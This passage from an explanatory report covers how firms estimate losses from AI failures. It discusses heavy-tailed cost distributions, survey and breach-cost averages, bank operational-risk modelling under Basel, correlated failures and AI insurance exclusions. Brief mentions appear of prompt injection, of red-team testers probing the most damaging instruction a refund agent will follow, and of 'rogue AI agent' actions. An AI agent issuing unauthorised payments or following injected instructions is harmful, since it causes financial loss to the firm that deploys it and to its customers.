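When costs differ this much, the average depends mostly on a few expensive incidents. Analysts often describe such costs with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the costs follow the familiar bell curve. It needs two numbers. One is the median, and the other is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms, σ, which describes how widely the costs spread. The mean is

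mean = median × e^(σ²/2).

Suppose one kind of incident has a median cost of $200,000 and σ is 2. About two thirds of incidents then cost between $27,000 and $1.48 million. The mean is $200,000 × e², which is also about $1.48 million, or more than seven times the median. About 84% of incidents cost less than the mean.

| Most expensive incidents | Each costs at least | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|
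| Top 10% | $2.6 million | 76% |
| Top 5% | $5.4 million | 64% |
| Top 1% | $21 million | 37% |

A firm that has recorded ten such incidents has a 60% chance of having seen none from the costliest 5%, which account for nearly two thirds of the losses. Its average loss per incident will usually be much too low if it has seen none of these, and too high if it has seen one. More careful bookkeeping would not correct either error, because both come from having too few incidents.

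Fitting the distribution to the ten incidents doesn't solve this. If their costs give an estimate of 2 for σ, the usual 95% range for the true value runs from about 1.4 to 3.7. Even if the firm knew the median was exactly $200,000, the mean could be anywhere from about $500,000 to $157 million.

The upper end of that range is absurd for most firms because real losses have limits, such as the most an agent can pay out before its account is empty. If no incident could cost more than $5 million, the same range for σ would give a mean between about $480,000 and $1.4 million. A payment limit can therefore make the average loss smaller and much easier to estimate. But it limits only the payments, so legal costs or lost customers can still push the total loss above it.

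The retailer's entry doesn't record whether the manager's $4.2 million is a mean, a typical cost or a worst case. People who are asked what an incident costs may well describe a typical one. If $4.2 million is the median and σ is 2, the mean is about $31 million, and the safeguard would save $689,000 a year. If the manager instead described the worst episode they could imagine, the mean is probably far below $4.2 million.

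### Averages from surveys

Survey averages combine the experience of hundreds of firms. EY, an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on AI governance, anonymously surveyed 975 senior executives online (EY, 2025). All had some responsibility for AI and worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Of these executives, 99% reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and 64% reported losses above $1 million. EY "conservatively" estimated the average loss at $4.4 million.

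EY's figure is very close to the retailer's $4.2 million, but it measures a company's total loss from all its AI risks, while the retailer needs the cost of one episode. EY's press release doesn't include the wording of the question or the period the losses cover. Respondents were most often affected by breaches of AI regulations (57%), damage to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). An executive could reasonably count the electricity bill for a large model as a loss, although it is a cost of using AI and not an incident.

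EY's *AI risk is already hitting the P&L. What do CFOs do next?* uses a still broader definition of loss. It includes spending on pilot projects that were never scaled up and on work redone because of poor training data, and gives an average loss of $4.9 million. For the 100 British respondents to the 2025 survey, EY (2025) gave an average of $3.9 million. The British press release also describes the 55% of firms that lost over $1 million as "nearly two-thirds".

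EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* sometimes compares firms that lost $1 million or less with firms that lost more than $10 million, which suggests that executives chose a band instead of entering a sum. If so, someone had to assume an average value for losses of "more than $10 million" to calculate the overall average. If a tenth of the firms were in that band, valuing their losses at $50 million each instead of $10 million would add $4 million to the overall average.

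The best-known average comes from the annual breach study that the Ponemon Institute conducts and IBM sponsors. IBM (2026) reports a mean cost of $4.99 million across 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach. The mean was $6 million for breaches in which the attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation or malware.

Neither number measures the cost of an AI system's failure. The $6 million is for breaches in which the attackers used AI, whether or not the victim used any. More than a fifth of the organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, but the most common causes were ordinary weaknesses in the systems around them. It is also unclear whether AI made the breaches more expensive. At least part of the difference may come from the choice of victims, because most of the AI-driven attacks hit critical infrastructure, especially financial services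 and energy, and breaches in financial services cost $6.3 million on average.

Even specialists mix these figures up. *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, from the security professionals' association ASIS International, gives $6 million as the global average for all breaches.

For the 2025 edition, IBM and Ponemon built their average from 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations, in which people were asked to place each cost on a number line. They added an extrapolated value for customers who left or never came, and included only breaches that exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records. The report warns that its sample is not scientific, so margins of error "can't be applied to this data". It also warns against using its cost per record for breaches of millions of records.

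If the 2026 edition used the same method, nobody can say how much of the 12% rise from the previous year's $4.44 million is chance, especially since each edition studies different organisations. Much of the total also depends on estimates. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), detection, escalation and lost business together made up $3.18 million of the $4.99 million. Investigators send invoices for some of this, but companies have to estimate how much they lose when customers leave.

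Leaving out the largest breaches makes the average steadier from year to year but also removes the cases that matter most when costs have a heavy tail. In the lognormal example, dropping the most expensive 5% of incidents would cut the mean from $1.48 million to about $560,000. IBM's average is therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating the cost of a medium-sized data breach, but a poor one for a disaster.

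### How a few answers can set the mean

In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, Florêncio and Herley (2016) examine surveys that asked people how much they had lost to online crime, and show how badly the averages can go wrong. When a few people suffer most of the losses, even a representative sample contains hardly any of them. Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 people and 2% of them are victims. Only 20 answers then contain a loss. If losses are as concentrated as wealth in the United States, about half of the estimate will come from one person.

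That person may also be wrong. Someone who lost $1,000 can understate the loss by at most $1,000 but can overstate it by any amount. Errors therefore don't cancel out, and a single exaggeration or typing mistake can outweigh all the accurate answers. In a 2006 survey of identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission, the analysts threw out two answers from a sample of about 5,000. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the national estimate, roughly tripling it. Microsoft (2016), a set of slides on the same research, presents a gambling survey in which the median was $500 and the mean was $200,000. A single answer accounted for 95% of that survey's estimate.

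Florêncio and Herley recommend dividing the mean by the median to see how concentrated the losses are. The ratio is about 4 for US wealth, and they consider an ordinary sample inadequate even at that level of concentration. They advise readers to discard any estimate that comes without a median or another measure of concentration.

The criticism applies only partly to the business surveys. Almost every firm in EY's sample reported a loss, so EY did not rely on a handful of victims. Since 64% of firms lost more than $1 million, the median must be above $1 million, and the mean is therefore less than about 4.4 times the median. The average could still be unreliable. If respondents could enter any sum, one executive who reported a loss of $1 billion would have raised the average by about $1 million. IBM's exclusion of very large breaches reduces this danger, though it doesn't verify the answers.

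A firm that wants to use such an average should at least ask for the median, the largest answers, and the share of the total that those answers make up. Without these figures, the retailer has no good reason to replace its own guess with $4.4 million or $4.99 million.

### Borrowing costs from similar failures

Another approach is to use the costs of failures that did not involve AI. Xu and colleagues do this with their 31 public losses, which they call "anchors" and which come mostly from data breaches, ransomware, software outages and similar events. They use the anchors to check that their assumed costs are on a plausible scale, and they state that they do not use them to estimate how often AI agents fail.

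The anchors constrain estimates only loosely. The customer support anchors range from Air Canada's $812 to the $292 million that a theft of payment card data cost the retailer Target, a ratio of about 360,000. Some of the largest sums in the collection are also uncertain. The $500 million for Delta's disruption after a faulty CrowdStrike update is the airline's own disputed claim, and the $2.3 billion for the attack on Change Healthcare is a company projection.

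Xu and colleagues therefore had to choose the average costs themselves. They assume lognormal costs, with a mean of $501,000 for a claim from a financial task and $13,400 for one from a web or customer support task. The $13,400 comes from a median of about $8,100 and a σ of 1. A σ of 2 would fit the anchors equally well but raise the mean to about $60,000. An expert review left 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but the researchers acknowledge that this did not confirm the size of the losses. They present their results as a way to compare policies, not as insurance rates.

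The retailer could not put $13,400 in its register either, because the study prices one task at a time and the retailer's episode may include thousands of refunds.

Borrowing a cost figure from an incident that didn't involve AI works best when the cost depends on what was damaged, not who or what damaged it. Restoring a deleted database takes about the same work whether an employee or an AI agent deleted it, and a firm must notify the same customers if either one leaks their records. The borrowed figure should come from a firm of similar size, cover the same parts of the cost and use the same unit. Borrowing is much less reliable for court awards and lost customers, because judges and the public may react differently when a machine is at fault.

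The retailer's best anchors for this estimate are probably in its own accounts. It may have had a leaked discount code, a software update that paid refunds twice, or an employee who approved refunds for friends. Such cases can show what an investigation costs, how much of the money the retailer recovers and how long a problem lasts before anyone notices.

The retailer then has to adjust for the agent's speed. At 2 million conversations a year, the agent handles about 11,000 in two days. If the system limits refunds to $100 per conversation and staff would notice a fault within two days, improper refunds could reach about $1.1 million at normal volumes. The retailer can check every number in that calculation, including the two days, which it can test by planting a fault. It can't check the $2.5 million for lost business and reputation in a similar way.

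## Adding up losses and what banks learned from trying

The retailer's board adds the refund agent's $155,400 to the figures for its other AI systems and takes the sum as the cost of AI failures in a typical year. This was the fourth premise behind the refusal, and it is half right. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even if the systems' failures are related, so the board's total is the correct average annual loss if every entry's expected annual loss is correct and no incident appears in two entries.

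But the total doesn't describe a typical year, because the refund agent costs nothing in most years and millions in a few. To judge how bad a year could get, a board needs the range of possible yearly losses, which it can't get by adding up the entries. The usual way to estimate that range is to simulate many years. Banks did this for more than a decade, under rules that used the results to set how much capital they had to hold, and they had far more data than anyone has on AI failures.

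### Simulating a year of losses

Shevchenko (2008), in *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk*, describes the simplest procedure:

1. Draw a number of incidents for one imaginary year. The usual choice is a Poisson distribution, which needs only the frequency and assumes that incidents arrive independently.
2. Draw a cost for each incident from a severity distribution, such as the lognormal.
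3. Add up the costs to get the year's loss.
4. Repeat, typically at least 100,000 times.
5. Take the average of all the years, which is the expected annual loss. Then sort the years by loss and read off the percentiles. In 100,000 years, the 99.9th percentile is about the 100th largest loss.

At the register's frequency of 0.037 refund episodes a year, about 96% of simulated years have none. The losses in the other years depend on the severity distribution. The table compares the register's fixed cost with a lognormal distribution that has the same mean and whose logarithm has a standard deviation (σ) of 2.

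| | Every episode costs $4.2 million | Costs vary, with a mean of $4.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $155,400 | $155,400 |
| 99th percentile | $4.2 million | $1.9 million |
| 99.9th percentile | $4.2 million | $27 million |

When costs vary, most episodes cost less than $4.2 million, which lowers the 99th percentile, but in one year in a thousand losses reach $27 million or more. A board that sees only the $155,400 can't tell which column describes its company's risk.

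The simulation also adds random error. In 100,000 simulated years, there is 95% confidence that the true 99.9th percentile lies between about the 80th and the 120th largest loss. Running more years narrows that range but does not correct a wrong frequency or severity distribution. A program can simulate ten million years and print a percentile to the nearest dollar even if both distributions were guesses.

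### The same method in commercial tools

Banks call this method the loss distribution approach. Security teams use a similar method called Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). Under its standard, The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, analysts estimate ranges for how often a loss happens and how much it costs, then combine them by Monte Carlo simulation (repeated random draws). Vendors now sell similar tools for AI. Kovrr's *Quantify AI Risk to Support Confident, Data-Driven Decisions* describes one that simulates the frequency and severity of AI incidents and reports an expected annual loss and a loss exceedance curve. Kovrr says its product is not based on FAIR, though it also divides risk into frequency and severity.

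Some versions of FAIR, including one described by the technology publisher TechTarget, multiply a frequency by a single cost. Banks draw a separate cost for every incident. With a single cost, all the incidents in a simulated year with 100 incidents cost the same. Cheap incidents can't offset expensive ones, so the yearly totals vary too much.

The bigger difference is that banks fitted their distributions to recorded losses, while FAIR users often type in a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. The sample code for *pyfair*, a free FAIR program, uses 20, 100 and 900 incidents a year and runs 10,000 simulations. It draws from a PERT distribution, a smooth curve whose mean is the lowest value plus four times the most likely plus the highest, all divided by six. Here the mean is 220 incidents, more than twice the most likely number. Raising the highest value to 1,800 would raise the mean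 to 370. The highest value, which people find hardest to judge, therefore has a large effect on the result. *Know Your Cyber Blind Spots* (2021), from the actuarial consultancy Milliman, warns that a PERT distribution amplifies errors in such guesses and may break down altogether.

Work on AI risk relies heavily on judgement too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks each scenario into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely an attack is to succeed and the harm it does. Threat reports and past cases help set the baseline values without AI, and AI systems' benchmark scores help estimate how much AI would change them. A simulation then combines experts' estimates. Lebo's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* tells companies to apply FAIR to generative AI, using their own data or their industry's.

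*The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025), a framework for measuring the return on AI investments, describes simulation as particularly valuable for AI because experts can supply distributions where historical data are limited. Simulation improves on multiplying two single numbers because it carries the experts' uncertainty through to the result. But if the experts' ranges are too narrow, the simulated range will be too narrow as well.

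Kovrr says it sets its numbers from data rather than from estimates for each scenario. It also concedes that AI has little loss history and that firms' AI tools change from month to month, so detailed estimates soon go out of date. It presents these as problems for FAIR, but they would also affect any collection of AI loss data.

An estimate is precise enough when more precision would not change the decision. The Open Group's standard illustrates this with someone who has to build a hangar for a Boeing 787 and is told that its wingspan is between 10 and 300 feet. The range is accurate but too wide to be of much use.

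### How banks came to model the worst year in a thousand

In 1995 a rogue trader's hidden bets brought down Barings, a British bank. The collapse drew attention to operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. *Rethinking Operational Risk Capital Requirements* (Sands, Liao and Ma, 2016) traces what followed. Sands had run the bank Standard Chartered until 2015. In 2004 the Basel Committee, through which banking supervisors agree on international standards, published its Basel II accord. The accord required banks to hold capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, against operational risk.

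Banks could calculate the requirement in three ways. The simplest was 15% of average annual income, and another applied rates of 12% to 18% to different lines of business. The third, the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), let a bank use its own model if its supervisor approved. The model had to estimate the 99.9th percentile of the bank's loss over one year. US regulators required large banks to use the AMA.

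An AMA bank had to use four kinds of information:

- its own losses, normally over at least five years
- losses at other banks
- scenarios that its experts thought possible
- facts about its business and controls

The Basel rules sorted losses into 56 cells, one for each combination of eight business lines and seven event types. Most banks fitted a frequency and a severity distribution to each cell they used and ran the simulation described above. A bank that couldn't justify its assumptions about how groups of losses were related had to add up the groups' 99.9th percentiles, as if every group had its worst year at the same time.

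No bank had enough large losses of its own, so banks pooled their records. Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, describe the largest pool, run by the industry association ORX. It held about 350,000 losses of more than €20,000 from 65 firms in 20 countries.

### One bank's data and three answers

In an example from a disguised US bank, Ames and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution to the losses in one cell. They found a long ridge of values for its two parameters that fitted almost equally well. Three points on the ridge implied that the bank needed $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion of capital, and the data couldn't show which was right.

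The cause is that many banks had to extrapolate from 10 or 15 years of data to a loss that they would exceed once in 1,000 years. The estimate depended mostly on the shape of the chosen distribution, which a few of the largest losses determined. Ames and colleagues also cite earlier work in which estimates of operational-risk capital varied tenfold and even twentyfold. When supervisors gave 15 banks the same hypothetical portfolios and asked for the capital needed against market losses, the answers differed only two- or threefold.

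Two of the three researchers worked for a consultancy that advised banks, and Scott took part under a consulting arrangement with the bank State Street. Banks had an interest in lower requirements, so the paper's policy advice deserves some caution, though anyone can reproduce the underlying problem with a calculator.

Suppose a firm has recorded 22 losses and estimates a median of $200,000 and a σ of 2. The standard error of σ is roughly σ/√(2*n*) = 2/√44, or 0.3, so the true value could easily be 1.7 or 2.3. The table shows what each value implies for a single loss, even if the firm knows the median exactly.

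| | σ = 1.7 | σ = 2 | σ = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Mean | $850,000 | $1.48 million | $2.8 million |
| 95th percentile | $3.3 million | $5.4 million | $8.8 million |
| 99.9th percentile | $38 million | $97 million | $244 million |

Raising σ by one standard error, from 2 to 2.3, multiplies the 99.9th percentile by about 2.5 and the mean by 1.9. The firm would need about 2,100 losses to reduce the standard error of the 99.9th percentile to about 10%. With only 22 losses, there is a 98% chance that none is as large as the one the firm is trying to estimate.

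The same thing happens with a whole bank's yearly loss. In *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) simulated banks with about 1,000 losses a year, of which only ten came from a heavy-tailed distribution. When they raised that distribution's σ from 2.5 to 2.8 for the large bank, the mean annual loss rose by 43%, from €769 million to €1.1 billion. The 99.9th percentile almost tripled, from €14.6 billion to €42 billion.

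Such errors also tend to make the average estimate too high. In the first table of σ values, overestimating σ by 0.3 adds $147 million to the 99.9th percentile, while underestimating it by 0.3 removes only $59 million. In *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness*, Opdyke (2014), who led operational-risk modelling at GE Capital, simulated 1,000 sets of losses for which the correct capital was $391 million. The estimates averaged $640 million, with a standard deviation of more than $834 million, even though the simulated losses met all the statistical assumptions that real losses violate. Opdyke proposes a correction that removes most of the bias and makes the estimates more precise, but it can't supply data on large losses that a bank has never recorded.

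### Distributions without a finite mean

For some of the distributions that researchers fitted to bank losses, even the expected loss is infinite. This happens if, for example, 10% of losses exceed $1 million, 1% exceed $10 million, 0.1% exceed $100 million, and so on without end. Each step up is to losses ten times larger and ten times rarer, so each adds the same amount to the mean, about $230,000, and the total grows without limit. A simulation will still produce an average, because any finite list of numbers has one, but that average tends to grow the longer the simulation runs.

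Shevchenko reports that a study of losses from many banks, collected in 2002, found infinite means for some lines of business, and cites Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006) on such models. No bank can lose an infinite amount. The result means the recorded losses don't determine the average, which depends on how the distribution continues beyond the largest recorded loss.

When tails are very heavy, adding the percentiles of separate risks can also understate the combined risk. If losses 100 times larger are only ten times rarer, the combined 99.9th percentile of two independent risks of this kind is about four times that of either one. Adding their separate percentiles, which the Basel rules treated as the cautious choice, would give about half the correct figure.

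### What the largest losses were

Sands and colleagues examined 3,250 bank losses that had become public. The largest 250 came to $468 billion, or 85% of the total, and 76% of that sum was regulatory penalties and related settlements. A few practices, such as mis-selling payment protection insurance and mortgage-backed securities, accounted for most of it.

Past losses were a poor guide to future penalties for misconduct. The median time from the start of an event to the announcement of the loss was six years, so a bank's loss records were weak evidence of its current conduct. Penalties rose steeply after 2008, and a model built on earlier data would have greatly underestimated them. A penalty also often led a bank to withdraw the product, which ended the problem. Sands and colleagues suggest that a penalty at another bank in the same market was probably a better warning than a bank's own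 history. They think statistical models do work for frequent small losses, such as card fraud and data-entry errors.

Pooling records eased the shortage of data but created another problem. ORX removed the description of each loss to protect the bank that had reported it. Ames and colleagues explain that banks which had never helped set the LIBOR interest rate could therefore find their capital driven by other banks' fines for rigging it, because they could not identify those fines in the data and argue for excluding them. LIBOR rigging could also be classified as either internal fraud or bad business practice, and the same large loss might barely affect the model in one category but hugely increase the capital requirement in another.

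### Why the Basel Committee gave up on the models

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed replacing the AMA and the two simpler methods with one formula. Sands and colleagues report that its main reason was that banks' methods had not converged, so investors and supervisors couldn't compare the results. The Committee also wanted less complexity. The formula combined a measure of the bank's size with its average losses over ten years, giving extra weight to losses above €10 million and €100 million.

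The international framework of 2017 included a standard formula, but the United States still has not finished adopting it. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a law firm's memo, describes the package that US agencies published on March 19, 2026 as their second full attempt, after one in July 2023. The new proposal removes internal models for operational risk, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026) gives June 18 as the deadline for comments and says the final rules would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported on December 1, 2026 that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its rules.

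### The case for keeping the models

Peters and colleagues argued that the Committee should standardise the AMA instead of abolishing it. Regulators would prescribe one flexible family of severity distributions, one way of fitting it and a core list of facts about controls, and each bank would apply these to its own losses. Results would be easier to compare, and banks would keep a model that distinguishes between their risks, whereas the proposed formula treated earthquakes, cyberattacks and human error as if they came from one process.

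They also found serious faults in the formula. In their simulation of 1,000 years for a bank whose size and risks never changed, the required capital could more than double from one year to the next. The formula used only one of the four kinds of information, the bank's own losses, so it took no account of new threats or better controls. It also gave banks a reason not to record losses. Some large banks could reduce their requirement by splitting up. In one example, a bank that needed €5.77 billion of capital would need a total of €5.39 billion if it split into two equal halves.

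These criticisms apply to the March 2016 draft. Even a simple formula can be unstable, because one very large loss can dominate a ten-year average. But the criticisms do not show that a bank could estimate its 99.9th percentile, and the same paper reports the jump from €14.6 billion to €42 billion.

Peters and colleagues, in criticising the Committee, give another example of the problem with estimating extreme percentiles. The Committee had derived an earlier version of the formula from loss models fitted to five years of data from each bank. The researchers tested the fitting procedure on simulated losses whose true 99.9th percentile was about €459 million. One way of solving its equations gave an average estimate of €1.06 billion. When they searched a wider range of parameter values, the average rose to €38 trillion. They reasonably conclude that more detailed data and expert opinion are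 needed, but a firm with few AI incidents has little detailed data to add.

### Systems that fail together

The basic simulation assumes incidents are independent. Ames and colleagues point to a clear exception at the banks, where one practice, careless mortgage lending before 2008, led to many legal claims. AI systems in one company can likewise fail for the same reason if they run on the same model.

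Suppose a company has ten AI systems, each fails in 5% of years, and each failure costs $1 million. The table compares independent systems with systems that always fail together because they share one faulty model.

| | Independent | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Chance of a year without failures | 60% | 95% |
| Chance that five or more fail | 0.006% | 5% |
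| 99.9th percentile | $4 million | $10 million |

Five or more systems would fail together about once in 16,000 years if they were independent, but once in 20 years with the shared model. The expected annual loss is the same in both cases, so adding up the register's entries doesn't reveal the difference. The company's own history may be falsely reassuring, because systems that share a model are more likely to have had a year without failures.

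Real systems will usually fall between these extremes because they have separate instructions, data and users. But even a small shared risk can make joint failures much more common. If the shared model fails in 1% of years and causes all ten systems to fail, and separate faults bring each system's total failure rate to 5% a year, then five or more systems fail together in about 1% of years. That is roughly 160 times as often as if the systems failed independently, although the shared model causes only a fifth of each system's failures.

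A company would need a very long record to measure this dependence from joint failures. It can more easily find out which systems use the same model, supplier or customer database, and then simulate the failure of each shared part. Insurers face a further problem when the same model causes losses at many of the companies they cover.

### What carries over to AI

Extreme percentiles are even harder to estimate for AI losses than they were for banks' losses. Banks had decades of public cases, a pool of 350,000 losses and specialist staff, and their data could still support estimates that differed by a factor of ten. A company with a dozen AI incidents can't do better by buying a tool that runs the same simulation. Its past incidents may also be less relevant, because AI systems change faster than the bank products that old losses came from. Some of those incidents may involve a model that the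 supplier replaced last month.

The problem with pooled data also applies to AI. If a vendor removed the descriptions from its loss data, the retailer couldn't tell whether an industry average included irrelevant cases such as Anthropic's copyright settlement. A model fitted only to past losses also can't show the benefit of a safeguard that a firm has just installed. US banks complained about this because regulators mostly refused to lower capital requirements in response to evidence of better controls. The regulators feared that banks would overrate their own controls, and a manager who wants to launch an AI system has the same temptation.

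AI adds another difficulty because some of its failures are not separate events. Huwyler contrasts prompt injection, which happens at a particular moment, with model drift, a gradual decline in performance. A simulation that starts by drawing a random number of incidents has no obvious way to include drift.

In other ways, a company using AI is better placed than a bank. Regulators had to set one percentile for every bank, and they chose the 99.9th, but no such rule applies to the retailer's refund agent. When deciding on a $120,000 safeguard, the retailer can leave out the worst year in a thousand unless such a year could ruin it. Ames and colleagues suggested that banks estimate a lower percentile, perhaps the 95th, and multiply it by a factor set by regulators. In the table of σ values, raising σ from 2 to 2.3 increased the 95th percentile by 64% and the 99.9th by 153%. An error of 64%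 is still large, but managers can use the 95th percentile for rough planning.

The retailer can also test its agent in ways that a bank can't test its sales staff. Trout and colleagues propose having testers attack the agent to find the upper end of the severity distribution, such as the most damaging instruction it will follow. They argue that a system that refuses unauthorised payments under sustained attack has a shorter tail. These tests provide useful evidence, but a clever thief may still find a weakness that the testers missed. A payment limit outside the model gives a firmer bound, if the limit works.

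Ames and colleagues observe that a bank has no clean way to eliminate operational risk, because it is part of everything the bank does. The retailer, however, can take away the agent's power to issue refunds, or run its systems on different models. If limits kept improper refunds by each of ten agents below $1.1 million before staff noticed, a fault in a model they all shared could cost about $11 million in refunds. The retailer can calculate that amount without knowing how likely the fault is, and can reduce it by lowering the limits or noticing faults sooner.

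## What AI insurance prices and exclusions show

A firm that can't estimate its AI losses could use an insurer's price instead. If an insurer offers to cover refund episodes for $50,000 a year, the argument goes, the retailer can enter $50,000 in its register rather than guess. The insurer has good reason to get the figure right because it loses money if it charges too little.

An insurer can learn things that a single firm can't. At the register's frequency, the retailer would wait about 27 years for one episode. An insurer that covered 1,000 retailers with similar agents would see about 37 episodes a year, and after one year it could estimate the long-run average at between about 26 and 51 a year. But this works only if the agents are similar and don't all fail together, and if the insurer can find out what it is covering.

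### Whether AI risks are insurable

Insurers have a standard checklist for such conditions, which Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's think tank, applied its nine criteria to generative AI:

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Hard to judge without systematic checks of the system |
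| Maximum loss | An amount the insurer can bear | One fault can spread widely or last a long time |
| Average loss | A moderate amount | Fines and misinformation can be very expensive |
| Frequency | Enough similar losses to learn from | Few data, and very different uses |
| Information | Knowledge close to the customer's own | Hard to verify a customer's systems and safeguards |
| Premium | A price that covers losses but is affordable | Uncertainty pushes the price up |
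| Coverage limit | A limit high enough for customers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some uses produce harmful or biased content |
| Law | Clear and lawful terms | Copyright and liability law are still changing |

According to the Association, the criteria that generative AI fails outright are all among the first five, which concern the losses themselves and what the insurer knows about them. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the Washington think tank CSIS counts three failures, five lesser difficulties and one criterion that generative AI meets. CSIS gives two lists of the three failures, and both include maximum loss and information, but the third is frequency on one list and average loss on the other. The Association calls its ratings subjective, so the count is only a rough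 guide.

Insurers therefore lack much of the evidence that the retailer lacks, and they know less than the retailer about its agent. They also face adverse selection, because customers with the riskiest systems have the most reason to buy cover, and moral hazard, because customers have less reason to be careful once they are covered.

The ratings are for generative AI as a whole, and some uses come much closer to meeting the criteria. According to the Association, narrow systems that classify or predict are relatively insurable. A refund agent with a working payment limit also has a known maximum loss, at least for the refunds.

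Insurers can also sell cover for risks that fail the test. Trout and colleagues point out that nuclear insurers were setting remarkably accurate prices by the 1970s with very little data. The Association urges insurers to try AI policies without waiting for perfect data. A policy's existence therefore doesn't show that anyone has measured the risk.

### What insurers exclude

Many US insurers use standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office, a part of the data company Verisk that has no connection with the standards body ISO. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Carrier Management (2026) gives Verisk's descriptions of them:

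- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from general liability policies.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a firm's products and completed work.

The retailer can learn nothing about refunds from these forms, because general liability policies cover harm to other people, not money that a firm gives away by mistake. The Geneva Association's table of coverage gaps lists a separate crime policy for the loss of financial assets.

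The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of employee benefits. CSIS quotes it as barring claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation may be enough to remove cover. Hinton, summarising RAND's report on insurability, notes that the exclusion also applies to staff training, vendor relationships and public statements about AI. An executive sued by investors for exaggerating the company's AI would have no cover.

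It is unclear how many insurers use such exclusions. RAND had no data on how many had adopted the Verisk forms, and Joe Lam, who helped write them, didn't know either. In a Claims Journal article that Carrier Management republished in July 2026, he said only that Verisk's customers were very interested. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. But insurers that file for an exclusion don't have to use it. AIG filed for one and said it had no current plans to use it.

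More exclusions are likely, because Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting some for AI agents. Lam defends exclusions because they let insurers keep a customer when one part of the risk is too uncertain. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

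### What insurers cover

RAND sorts insurers into three groups: those that exclude AI losses, those that expressly cover them and those whose policies don't mention them. One insurer can belong to different groups for different kinds of policy. The Geneva Association, CSIS and Hinton describe these products from the second group:

| Seller | What it covers | Published trigger or condition | Published limit |
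|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Losses when a model performs badly | Accuracy or error rate misses an agreed level | None found |
| Armilla | Errors, hallucinations and regulatory violations | None found | $25 million |
| AIUC (Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company) | AI agents | None found | $50 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a firm's use of generative AI | A claim made during the policy period | None found |
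| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, data used without permission, breaches of the EU AI Act | The customer develops or deploys its own generative model | None found |
| Coalition | Security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes | None found | None found |
| PICC (China) | Generated content that infringes copyright, portrait rights or reputation | A formal claim first filed during the policy period | None found |

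Few of these would suit the retailer. AXA XL's cover doesn't apply because the retailer rents its model. Testudo's wouldn't pay for the refunds, because customers who receive too much money have little reason to sue. Munich Re's approach fits better. The retailer and Munich Re could agree on a maximum rate of improper refunds, and Munich Re would pay for losses if the agent exceeded it, even if nobody sued. Munich Re bases its price on the model's error rate, so this premium does contain an estimate, but of a common failure that the retailer can also measure by checking a sample of its own conversations.

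Product descriptions are weak evidence of what an insurer would pay. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public materials named it, even though only the contract could confirm the cover. The paper treats the result as an upper limit on the cover insurers have publicly offered.

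The largest group of insurers in RAND's grouping has policies that don't mention AI. Such "silent" policies may pay for an AI loss, but a dispute is more likely. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, gives cyber and professional liability policies as examples. CSIS describes advice that security chiefs check how their policies define "user", because a definition limited to employees and contractors may not cover the actions of a rogue AI agent.

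Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent policies as of March 2026. The premiums for these policies mostly include no estimate of AI losses. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, found that general liability insurers don't model or price AI risks. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, the organisers warned that most answers were based on opinion and that insurers collected little data on customers' use of AI. Most firms therefore can't use the premium they already pay in place of an estimate in the register.

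### A formula for pricing AI agents

In July 2026 Trout and colleagues proposed a way to price AI agents explicitly:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Trout's employer, AIUC, sells such insurance and, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, also certifies AI agents. It would therefore benefit if insurers followed the paper's advice to reward certified systems. The formula is a sketch of how insurers could set prices, and the researchers don't test it against claims.

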